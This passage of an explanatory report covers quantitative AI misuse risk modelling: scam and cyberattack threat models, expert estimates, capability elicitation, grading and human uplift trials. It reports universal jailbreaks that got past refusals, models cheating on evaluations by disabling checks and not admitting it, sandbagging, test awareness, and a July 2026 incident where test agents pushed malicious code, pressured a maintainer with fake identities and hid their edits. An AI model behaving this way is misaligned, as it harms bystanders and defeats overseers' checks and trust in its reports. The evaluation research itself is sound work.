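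AI can also change who reaches the later steps. Of every 100 customers who answered the original call, 20 agreed to move their money and two paid. With the better script, 60 agree, but the extra 40 may be warier people who back out when the bank warns them. If only 1% of those 40 pay, there are 2.4 payments per 100 answered calls, and the success rate over all attempts is 1.2% rather than 3%.

If AI helps at several steps, the error is in the opposite direction. If the model also coaches the customer past the bank's warnings and raises the last step's chance of success to 0.2, the overall success rate would be 6%. Jackson and colleagues consider this kind of link between steps likely in cyberattacks, because a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Most current risk models still assume independence, partly because accounting for correlations takes a lot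 of work. Five parameters have ten pairwise correlations, and ten parameters have 45.

The result also depends on whether the gang has a second route. Suppose it could instead steal the customer's password, with a 2% chance of success. A gang that can try only one method would have chosen password theft before AI, so the better script raises its success rate to 3% from 2%, rather than from 1%. If it can try both, and the two outcomes are independent, its chance of success rises from 2.98% to 4.94%. A payment check that blocks the transfer scam completely would still leave the password route open.

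### Linking benchmark scores to probabilities

There is little data on how often criminals with a given AI model complete a given step, so researchers ask experts for estimates, usually through a structured procedure. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes the Delphi method as using repeated rounds, anonymised feedback and controlled interaction. In a variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts make private estimates, discuss their reasons and then revise their estimates. The organisers combine the final estimates mathematically and don't press the experts to agree.

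Murray and colleagues tested this approach on a single step, a criminal group's attempt to create and deploy malware against a large company. They used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. They chose five puzzles with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they asked experts how likely the group was to succeed if that was the hardest puzzle its language model could solve. Forecasters had put the chance without a model at 25%. The experts put it at 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

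Only seven experts gave a full set of estimates, and the researchers dropped the responses of two who had misread the question. The remaining experts, who had worked in two separate groups, disagreed. For the fourth puzzle, one group's final estimates were 55–60%, and both members of the other gave 33%. The group with the higher estimates thought many gangs lacked technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. The other group thought real malware development was much messier than solving puzzles. More puzzles of the same kind would not settle this disagreement, because the groups differed over what success at a puzzle implies about crime.

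*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* extended the method to nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, the researchers estimated every term of the expected-harm formula, first without AI and then with models of different abilities. They measured ability with Cybench and with BountyBench, which tests models on real software flaws. They combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value from each expert's range and calculates the resulting harm.

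The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Because each risk model required about 50 estimates from every expert, the panel covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, play five different experts.

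The best AI systems of October 2025 raised expected harm above the level without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in amateur phishing. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios. Estimates of expected harm were higher still for models able to solve all the benchmark tasks.

The fall in the other two scenarios, elite espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, is partly an artefact. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the no-AI estimates. This removed a long tail of very costly outcomes, which lowers the average even if AI has no effect on the attacks. In the one scenario that human experts also judged, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as damage,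 were often lower, by up to 70%, and the humans expected a much larger rise in total harm. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Comparisons between scenarios also need caution, since most rest on simulated opinion.

Another approach is to estimate the resources an attack requires instead of probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes work by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), who used more than 12,000 real incidents of AI use in cyberattacks to choose representative attacks. They asked experts which steps used at least 10% of an attacker's resources, then measured how much AI reduced the resources those steps required. This is useful when AI lets attackers use fewer resources without making the attack more likely to work.

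### Adoption and impact

The nine cyber models assume that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda consider whether attackers would do so, and argue that capability tests cover only part of a risk assessment. A test identifies a dangerous capability and gives some idea of how reliably it works. A full assessment also has to consider how often attackers would use the capability, which depends on factors such as cost and required skill, and how much damage would follow. The damage depends on who adopts the capability, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it brings in new attackers.

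Phishing illustrates the argument. Criminals were slow to use AI for it. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit organisation, recorded a gradual rise in attacks until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a provider of free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda take this as a sign that writing emails was probably not the bottleneck. Their other explanation is that researchers may have tested the wrong skill. They cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply.

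Their own experiment covered a more ordinary use of chatbots. They wrote 100 neutrally phrased technical questions that a hacker might ask during an attack, and put them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied with 90–99% of the requests and answered 33–55% correctly. The two researchers judged the risk to be moderate, though a capability test alone might have suggested a serious danger. They reasoned that the help sped up known techniques without greatly reducing costs, and that users still needed technical knowledge.

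The researchers consider the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities criminals will adopt, so broad testing is valuable as an early warning. They accept that any framework will miss things, but reply that researchers with limited time still have to set priorities. Both points seem right, and they are compatible if quick tests cover many capabilities and more demanding studies concentrate on those that attackers have reason to use. The "moderate" verdict is less secure than the general argument because it rests on the researchers' judgement of adoption and impact, not on measurements of either, and it applies to models that are now long out of date. They also said that much higher accuracy in a freely downloadable model would increase their concern.

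### Weaknesses and remedies

No threat model includes every pathway. Jackson and colleagues report concerns that many current risk models are in effect lower bounds, which are useful for comparing countermeasures but poor evidence that a system is safe. The choice of pathways can also bias the results. The nine-scenario study included only attacks in which its authors expected AI to help, so its finding that AI raised the risk in seven of the nine is weak evidence about cybercrime as a whole. Other omissions raise estimates. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* leaves out the benefits of AI to defenders and therefore calls its estimate an upper bound. A model that omits some pathways as well as AI-assisted defence gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on total harm.

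One remedy is to search from both ends, asking what each capability could lead to and what could cause each harm. Another is to build several models on different assumptions. If their estimates of the total damage differ but the same countermeasure works best in all of them, analysts can still use them to choose a countermeasure. Neither remedy deals fully with new crimes. A crime that nobody commits today has a baseline of zero, so multiplying the baseline by an estimate of uplift always gives zero. Analysts have to estimate the new total directly, with little to base it on.

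Experts may be too sure of their estimates. An expert who disagrees with well-informed colleagues should normally give a wider range, and the nine-scenario study checked whether its human experts did so. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. This suggests that some experts gave ranges that were too narrow, although the whole group could also have been wrong. Researchers can check this more directly by asking experts questions with known answers and counting how often their ranges contain those answers. It also helps if experts make their own estimates before seeing anyone else's, since a finished model can anchor their judgement. Where an experiment can safely measure a step, its results should replace expert estimates.

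Crimes also change faster than the models of them. The ransomware group Cl0p was known for both locking and stealing victims' files, but it increasingly only steals them, so a model that requires the locking step would describe a method the group is giving up. A threat model should therefore be dated and list the assumptions that must hold for it to stay valid. Shared components, such as a common description of how criminals obtain passwords, would let researchers update many models at once. Experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues organised still doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

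Secrecy makes all these problems harder to fix. Criminals rarely reveal their failures and companies often hide breaches, so researchers seldom know how many attempts there are for each success. AI developers also disclose little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 14% for risk modelling because its likelihood and severity scores did not come from step-by-step pathways, and recommended that it develop and publish such pathways. Confidential access to company data can help, as can the incident reports that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require. Publishing every detail could give criminals instructions, so Jackson and colleagues favour tiered disclosure, in which regulators might see the full risk model while the public sees its structure and main assumptions.

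For a common crime such as fraud, researchers can also compare a threat model's predictions with what happens. If the model predicts a tenfold increase in losses and losses stay level, either the model is wrong or defenders have adapted in a way it left out. Researchers can't wait for a catastrophic attack to test a model, but they can vary each estimate within its plausible range to find out which ones would change the decision.

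## Capability elicitation and what a model can do when pushed

A threat model of the bank scam needs an estimate of how well a language model could do the gang's work, and a casual test may underestimate this. The model might write a weak script because the tester gave it a one-line request or no examples of the bank's real messages, or it might refuse to help. Capability elicitation is meant to remove such obstacles.

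A model's capability differs from its default behaviour and its willingness. Default behaviour is what the model does with an ordinary prompt and standard settings, and willingness is whether it goes along with a request. A bank that wants to know how often a chatbot wrongly reassures customers should test the default behaviour, because customers won't spend a week perfecting their prompts. A gang might spend that long, and it will also look for ways around refusals. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guidance from nine countries and the European Union, says that elicitation need not always aim for the upper limit. Evaluators should bring out performance at the level their question concerns.

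### Ways to raise a model's score

The easiest way to elicit a capability is to write a better prompt, such as one that asks the model to break a problem into parts. Tools help when a task requires more than text. For example, a model that can run code can test the program it writes. An *agent scaffold* is software around a model that feeds results back to it and lets it work over many steps. Evaluators can also generate several answers and pick the best, or have copies of a model criticise one another. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples of the task. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more computing power in training.

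The benefit of a scaffold depends on the task and the date. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares the best models in a minimal scaffold with agents in the best scaffolds built by outside developers. On SWE-bench, a set of software engineering problems, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024. The gap later narrowed, though perhaps only because the benchmark had become too easy to show differences between good systems.

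AISI staff also spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold for hacking tasks to measure how much better the model could perform. They changed the scaffold's instructions, command-line tool and handling of long tasks. The model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The new scaffold needed only about 13% as many tokens as the old one to reach a 25% success rate, so an attacker using it could get the same results for roughly an eighth of the price.

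The 10-point gain may slightly overstate how much the scaffold helps. AISI's account is inconsistent about whether staff measured the gain on the same tasks they used to tune the scaffold, and a scaffold tuned to particular tasks usually does worse on new ones.

### Separating development tasks from test tasks

AISI's protocol is a checklist meant to prevent such errors. Researchers establish a baseline, plan their analysis, and run a small pilot. They then try prompts and scaffolds, fix gross failures, and report negative results as well as positive ones so that colleagues don't repeat the work. AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, because methods often transfer badly between models and tasks.

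The most important statistical rule is to tune on one set of tasks and report results from another. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 25 tasks, and every prompt has a 50% chance of success on each task. The best of the 20 will score about 68% on average by luck alone. Its expected score on fresh tasks would still be 50%.

The International Network, citing AISI's protocol, suggests dividing the tasks into three sets. Evaluators closely read the model's answers to an exploratory set of two to five tasks to spot obvious problems. They compare prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, and keep the remaining 20–30% unseen as an evaluation set until they have finished tuning. These percentages are only a rule of thumb. With 50 tasks, a 20% evaluation set contains ten, too few for a precise estimate, while a benchmark with thousands of tasks doesn't need most of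 them for tuning.

### Larger computing budgets

Evaluators normally stop a model after a fixed number of tokens, steps or hours. This controls costs, but it can turn a slow success into a failure. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes what happened when AISI and the security company Irregular raised the limits on hacking tasks. Recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and they solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success increased roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

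$$S(T) \approx a + b\log_2 T$$

Here *S* is the success rate, *T* the number of tokens per attempt, *a* a constant and *b* the gain from each doubling of tokens. Going from 20 to 40 million tokens therefore raises the success rate about as much as going from 10 to 20 million, but costs twice as much. The relationship can hold only over a limited range, since the success rate can't exceed 100%. At the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average.

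In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended this work to 12 models and seven benchmarks. For five of the benchmarks, they measured the gain from exceeding the largest budget evaluators typically allow.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
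| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The first two gains are large but uncertain, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Scores on the software benchmarks rose little because evaluators already allow generous budgets for them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks, but measures it from a starting budget of 1 million tokens.

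Extra computing barely improved scores on HealthBench, even though models typically get very little of it on that benchmark. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or trying an exploit. If so, it may help less with writing a scam script, because a model has no similar way to test whether a customer would believe it.

Small token budgets also distort comparisons over time, because they cut off the longest tasks first. AISI measures the length of a hacking task by how long it would take a skilled person. With 80% reliability, the strongest models could complete tasks of about two hours at 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours at 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the past year's trend in task length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI therefore wants evaluators to report a curve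 of success against budget. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Matching the effort to the attacker

An evaluator with such a curve must still decide which part of it describes the attacker. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the high end shows what well-resourced actors could achieve and the low end shows what poorer ones could. Attackers also differ in technical skill and in knowledge of the subject, which they need to write good prompts and recognise good answers.

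The gang in the bank scam has a chatbot subscription and runs phone scams for a living. A test with one casual prompt would understate the risk, because the gang has good reason to refine its prompts and will reuse any that work. A test that used custom fine-tuning and weeks of work by AI specialists would measure what the model can do with resources no such gang has. If an analyst multiplied that result by the number of real gangs in the expected-harm formula, the estimate would be much too high. The same test might still understate the risk from a state intelligence service.

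Money is unlikely to be the main constraint when a long attempt costs $10. Lack of skill is a more plausible one, but it can disappear quickly if someone sells a good scaffold to people who couldn't have built it. It is therefore useful to report a stronger test's result beside an estimate matched to the gang's current skill and budget, as a warning of what the gang may soon be able to do.

Testing as hard as possible is right when a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because nobody can foresee every trick that users will discover, the developer can't take the weights back, and anyone can cheaply remove the model's refusals. But it is the wrong way to estimate how much fraud today's criminals will commit this year.

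The number of attempts has to suit the attacker too. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

so a 5% chance becomes 64% over 20 attempts. A hacker can often see whether an exploit has worked and try again, so counting the best of many attempts may be fair. A scammer who makes a customer suspicious may not get another chance. Feedback also makes a difference. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and counted a run as a success if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when they didn't.

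### Refusals that look like inability

Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 requests for help with fraud and gives useful help with 30 of the other 40. Its overall score is 30%, but it succeeded on 75% of the tasks it attempted. The second figure may also misstate the model's ability, because the refused requests might have been harder. A better test uses a version of the model without its safeguards, which AISI can sometimes get from developers.

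Refusals can also be hard to detect from a pass rate. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 agent transcripts that found refusals and faulty tool use, either of which can make a capable model fail. The International Network recommends reading transcripts, especially those of failed runs, and using software to search for phrases typical of refusals.

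Evaluators who treat a model's refusal as inability may badly underestimate what a determined attacker can do with it. By late 2025, AISI had found *universal jailbreaks*, methods that get around refusals for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. One model took an expert 10 minutes to break, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. A threat model should therefore include refusals among the existing barriers, as one that only some attackers have the time and skill to overcome.

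Conversely, a model's willingness to answer a question doesn't show that it can answer correctly. The models that Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested rarely refused a hacking question, but their answers were often wrong.

### Checking the grader

A computer can easily mark a multiple-choice question or check whether a program runs, but marking a scam script takes judgement. Evaluators often use an *autograder*, a language model that scores another model's outputs, usually against criteria written by experts. For its written biology tasks, AISI has two grading models apply a ten-point scale, and researchers tested selected answers in a laboratory to check that the scale made sense.

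The usual check on an autograder is to have experts mark a representative sample of the same answers. Evaluators can then use the sample to correct the overall result, with a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{f}_{\text{all}} + (\bar{y}_{\text{sample}} - \bar{f}_{\text{sample}})$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the autograder's average score and $\bar{y}$ the experts' average. Suppose that an autograder passes 60% of 10,000 scam scripts. In a sample of 200, it also passes 60%, but the fraud investigators pass only 50%. The corrected estimate is 60 + (50 − 60) = 50%.

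The correction is only as precise as the sample allows. If the autograder passed 24 scripts that the investigators failed, and failed four that they passed, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. Investigators could reduce it by marking more scripts themselves, but having the autograder mark another 10,000 would hardly help. Evaluators should also check the autograder separately for each model they compare, because it might pass too many of one model's scripts and too few of another's, even if its average is right.

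### Why more runs may not give a broader answer

Automatic marking makes it cheap to run the same task thousands of times, which can give a false impression of certainty. If an evaluator runs each of *J* tasks *K* times, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of the average score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{tasks}}}{J} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}{JK}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{tasks}}$ is how much true success rates vary between tasks, and $\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}$ is how much results vary between repeats of one task. Extra runs shrink only the second term.

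Suppose a model attempts each of ten hacking tasks 1,000 times. It succeeds 50% of the time on average, and its success rates on individual tasks typically differ from that average by 30 percentage points. The standard error is about 0.4 points for those ten tasks alone, but about 9.5 points if they are treated as a sample of hacking tasks in general. Even the larger figure is optimistic, since evaluators seldom choose tasks at random. Because variation between tasks adds so much uncertainty, AISI calculates its margins of error from the differences between tasks. It normally repeats each task only ten times.

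### Cheating, sandbagging and test awareness

A model can also pass a test without having the skill the test is supposed to measure. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), defined evaluation cheating in 2025 as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators implemented it. Some models found the answers online, and others disabled the checks on their code. In CAISI's records, the share of runs that succeeded through cheating ranged from at least 0.1% to at least 4.8%, depending on the benchmark and type of cheating. The highest figure was for models that crashed a server instead of exploiting the specific flaw the task was testing.

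AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) counts attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. Every model checked had tried to cheat on AISI's hacking tasks without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently cheat more. AISI believes no successful cheating inflated its published results, because staff review the transcripts. However, cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by the non-profit METR.

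Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. The models often didn't acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI instead used a language model to search the full record of each run, and tested this monitor on cases of cheating that people had already found. The monitor can miss some cheating, so AISI treats the measured rates as lower bounds.

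How much cheating matters depends on the threat model. Looking up a published solution is no evidence of skill against a new target. But crashing a server is a real attack even if the task asked for a different one, since a criminal wouldn't care about the task's rules.

*Sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, would make a model look safer than it is. AISI has confirmed that models can do this subtly when told to. In 2025, it ran an automated search of more than 2,700 test transcripts and found no model reasoning about underperforming on its own initiative, though a few noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. This is only partly reassuring, because the search relied on what models wrote, and the 2026 cheating results show that models often leave relevant reasoning out.

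Test awareness is also hard to rule out, because a model may detect a test without mentioning it. Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to contain it. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators. More realistic tests may give fewer clues, but they can put people outside the test at risk.

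### The July 2026 incident

In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents under test had acted against real people and organisations in late July. Researchers had been comparing seven models in 122 runs on two simulated computer networks. They let the agents use the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, both common practice when measuring maximum capability. On 28 July, security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour.

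In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. One agent also left instructions and accounts online, which later agents found and used. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

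AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not escaped from their sandbox. Nobody had specifically told them to use it only for that purpose or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, although agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. AISI had a warning a week before the alert, when it described how a model facing an impossible hacking task ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. AISI acknowledges that it did not reconsider its internet access policy quickly enough as models improved.

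Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but this is not an estimate of how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. The filters were off, and most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI also can't be certain when the agents understood that their targets were real.

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. These changes make testing safer, but a hacking test with restricted internet access is less like a real attack. Evaluators can instead simulate the outside world. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on simulated software projects more often than the company's earlier models. Simulations protect bystanders, but the results are hard to interpret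 if the model recognises the simulation. It might behave better because it has detected a test, or worse because it treats the victims as fictional.

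## Usage experiments with people

Usage experiments measure how much better people do with a model than without it, which the expected-harm formula depends on. Capability tests show only what the model can do when evaluators use it. A gang might apply the model's good advice incorrectly, or might have done just as well without it.

AISI distinguishes two kinds of experiment with people. A *human uplift study* measures how much a system helps people with a task, such as planning a laboratory procedure. A *human-impact study* measures how a system affects its users, for example their political opinions or emotional dependence. Some trials find that AI makes people perform worse, even though the word "uplift" suggests an improvement. Organisations also use the word differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that OpenAI has used it for gains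 from one model version to the next, with no human participants.

### The effect nobody can observe

Suppose a bank wants to know whether a chatbot helps its customers recognise scam messages. Let $Y_i(1)$ be customer *i*'s score with the chatbot and $Y_i(0)$ the same customer's score without it. The average effect on *N* customers is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\right]$$

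The bank can see only one of the two scores for each customer. Testing everyone twice doesn't fully solve the problem, because the first test gives customers practice for the second.

Comparing customers who already use chatbots with those who don't can be badly misleading. Imagine 100 cautious customers, who recognise 80% of scams alone and 90% with a chatbot, and 100 careless ones, who recognise 40% alone and 50% with a chatbot. The chatbot improves everyone's score by 10 percentage points. But if 80 of the careless customers use it and only 20 of the cautious ones do, users will recognise 58% of scams and non-users 72%. The chatbot will seem to do harm:

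$$\underbrace{58 - 72}_{\text{observed difference}} = \underbrace{10}_{\text{effect on users}} + \underbrace{(48 - 72)}_{\text{difference without any chatbot}}$$

Random assignment removes the last term, on average. If the bank tosses a coin for each customer, each group should get about half of the cautious customers and half of the careless ones, and the scores will be about 70% and 60%. The group without the chatbot then shows how the other group would have done without it. The coin toss also tends to balance traits the bank never thought to measure, although chance can leave the groups uneven in a small trial.

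The method rests on several assumptions. One customer's assignment must not affect another's score, as it could if people with the chatbot shared its advice. Everyone in the chatbot group must get the same treatment. Customers who drop out must not differ between the groups in ways that matter. Finally, assignment must affect scores only through the chatbot. The trial guidelines describe two ways this last assumption can fail. People who learn that they won't get AI may become discouraged, which exaggerates its benefit, or they may work harder to prove a point, which hides the benefit.

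Even an accurate average can hide differences between participants. An average effect of zero might mean that the chatbot helps beginners and hinders experts. In misuse studies, the few people who gain most may matter more than the typical participant.

### Choosing the people, the task and the comparison

A study of whether a language model makes inexperienced scammers more persuasive should use participants who resemble the people a gang might recruit. The researchers can't let them defraud anyone, so they need a harmless substitute task, such as having participants message volunteers and try to get a made-up security code out of them.

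The comparison group should have what a scammer without AI would have, such as web search and an old script. If it had nothing, the model would get credit for help that a search engine could have given. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), Vaccaro, Song and colleagues recommend a third condition in which the AI does the task alone. If people succeed 20% of the time, the AI 60%, and people with AI 50%, then the AI has helped the people, but their involvement has made the results worse than the AI's alone.

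Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it. Ratios are easy to compare across tasks, but they don't show the absolute change. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a ratio of 5. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, which the researchers treat as a warning that the model has created a new capability. In a small trial, however, the lack of successes without AI may be due to chance. If the true success rate without AI is 10%, a group of ten people will have no successes about 35% of the time.

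A one-hour session is cheap and easy to supervise, but it doesn't show what a gang of scammers could do after months of practice. Testing people who have never used a chatbot shows the effect of first use, while training participants beforehand gives a better idea of what regular users could do. Paying participants for each success gives them a motive like a scammer's, but it also gives the comparison group a reason to use AI secretly.

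The study should measure an outcome close to the harm, so the share of volunteers who give up the code is a better measure than a grader's opinion of the messages. If the study does need graders, they shouldn't know which participants had access to AI.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose the researchers expect 10% of attempts to succeed without AI and want to be able to detect a rise to 20%, with each participant making one attempt. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, and want an 80% chance (called *power*) of detecting the effect if it is real. The usual approximation for the number of people in each group is

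$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha} + z_{\text{power}})^2\,[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two success rates, and the *z* values, 1.96 and 0.84, come from the normal distribution. This gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.09 + 0.16)}{0.10^2} \approx 196$$

or about 200 people per group.

Many studies are much smaller. A trial with 55 people per group would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting this doubling. If the success rate were 10% in both groups, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 points, so AI might still have doubled the success rate. To support a claim that AI makes no important difference, researchers need an *equivalence test*, which checks whether every plausible effect is small enough to ignore.

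The experts disagree about which error to guard against. The trial guidelines set a strict threshold of 0.005 because false alarms could set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the 0.05 threshold but want 95% power, because missing a dangerous model could do more harm than a false alarm. In the example, the stricter threshold requires about 333 people per group and the higher power about 325. A trial that met both standards would need about 500 per group. Where that is impossible, the choice of standard should depend on the decision the trial will inform. A regulator deciding whether to order more tests can tolerate false alarms better than one deciding whether to ban a product.

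### Nine practical challenges

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them in mid-2025. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants. Seven of the studies were at least partly about worst-case misuse. The researchers grouped the problems with these studies into nine challenges and judged which kind of validity each one threatens.

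| Challenge | Validity threatened | Some proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks cover only some routes to a harm | Construct | Shared libraries of tasks, with scores for each sub-task |
| AI is part of everyday tools, so "without AI" is hard to define | Construct | Agreed conventions for comparison groups |
| The people of interest are hard to recruit | External | Natural experiments when companies release products in stages |
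| Participants differ in their skill with AI | Internal, external | Training, and random assignment within skill levels |
| The model changes during the study | Construct, internal | Guaranteed access to fixed versions |
| The comparison group uses AI or learns from those who do | Internal | Monitoring, separation of the groups, restricted devices |
| Participants know whether they have AI, and their expectations affect the results | Internal, external | Graders who don't know the groups, and statistical checks afterwards |
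| Commercial and security concerns limit what researchers publish | External | Independent advisory boards, with fuller reports for approved readers |
| Results are hard to apply to later models and users | External | Explicit baselines and fuller documentation |

Another suggestion was to use AI agents as stand-in participants in pilot studies, which could be a cheap way to find badly designed tasks. The list of remedies has limits, since only one interviewee worked for an AI company and nobody has yet tested how well the remedies work together.

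**Changing models.** While planning a cybersecurity study, one interviewee noticed that a public model had begun to refuse more requests, though its name hadn't changed. In a three-month trial, early and late participants might use different systems. If an update affects everyone in the AI group equally, the comparison with the group without AI can stay fair, but the study then measures the effect of a changing product. If the update reaches only some participants, the AI group no longer receives a single treatment. Researchers can avoid this by running a model with downloadable weights on their own computers, but then they can't study the strongest commercial systems.

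**Comparison groups that use AI anyway.** A patient in a drug trial usually can't buy the experimental drug, whereas anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. Suppose AI raises the success rate by 10 points for anyone who uses it, 80% of the AI group use it, and 20% of the comparison group do so secretly. The groups will differ by only 6 points:

$$10 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 6$$

Paskov and colleagues report several defences against cheating, including laptops that block AI sites and an "amnesty" in which participants can admit to cheating without penalty. Some researchers remove the people who broke the rules, which can make the estimate worse. The most determined members of the comparison group may be the most likely to cheat, and removing them would make AI look more useful than it is. The trial guidelines recommend first comparing all participants by assigned group, which is called *intention-to-treat*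 analysis. As a secondary check, researchers can estimate the effect on those who used AI because of their assignment. Here that effect is 6 divided by 0.6, or 10 points.

Researchers can't recruit a representative sample of fraudsters or terrorists, so they use students or professionals as stand-ins. Students may try less hard than a gang with money at stake, but they may also be better educated and more comfortable with chatbots, so the bias could go in either direction.

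Substitute tasks add a second gap, since uplift on them may not predict uplift on the real task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing each task by features such as the expertise and time it requires, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. They have not yet tested the scheme. At the minimum correlation they suggest in their appendix, 0.25, uplift on the substitute task would account for only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the real one. Researchers also cannot ethically test whether uplift on safe tasks predicts uplift on truly dangerous ones.

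Trial results go out of date as people get better at using AI and companies replace their models. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people confuse how well users do with a model today and how well they would do after several years of practice. A trial run now measures only how well they do today.

The baseline can move too. If success rises from 10% to 14%, then 20%, then 28% over three generations of models, researchers who compare each model only with the last one may see modest gains, even though the rate has nearly tripled. Repeating the trial for every model would be too slow. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores and saving trials for spot checks and worrying forecasts. This approach is sensible in principle, but their review of public studies contains only nine numerical uplift ratios, all from tasks related to biological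 threats, which is too few to fit a reliable general formula.

### What the 2026 guidelines add

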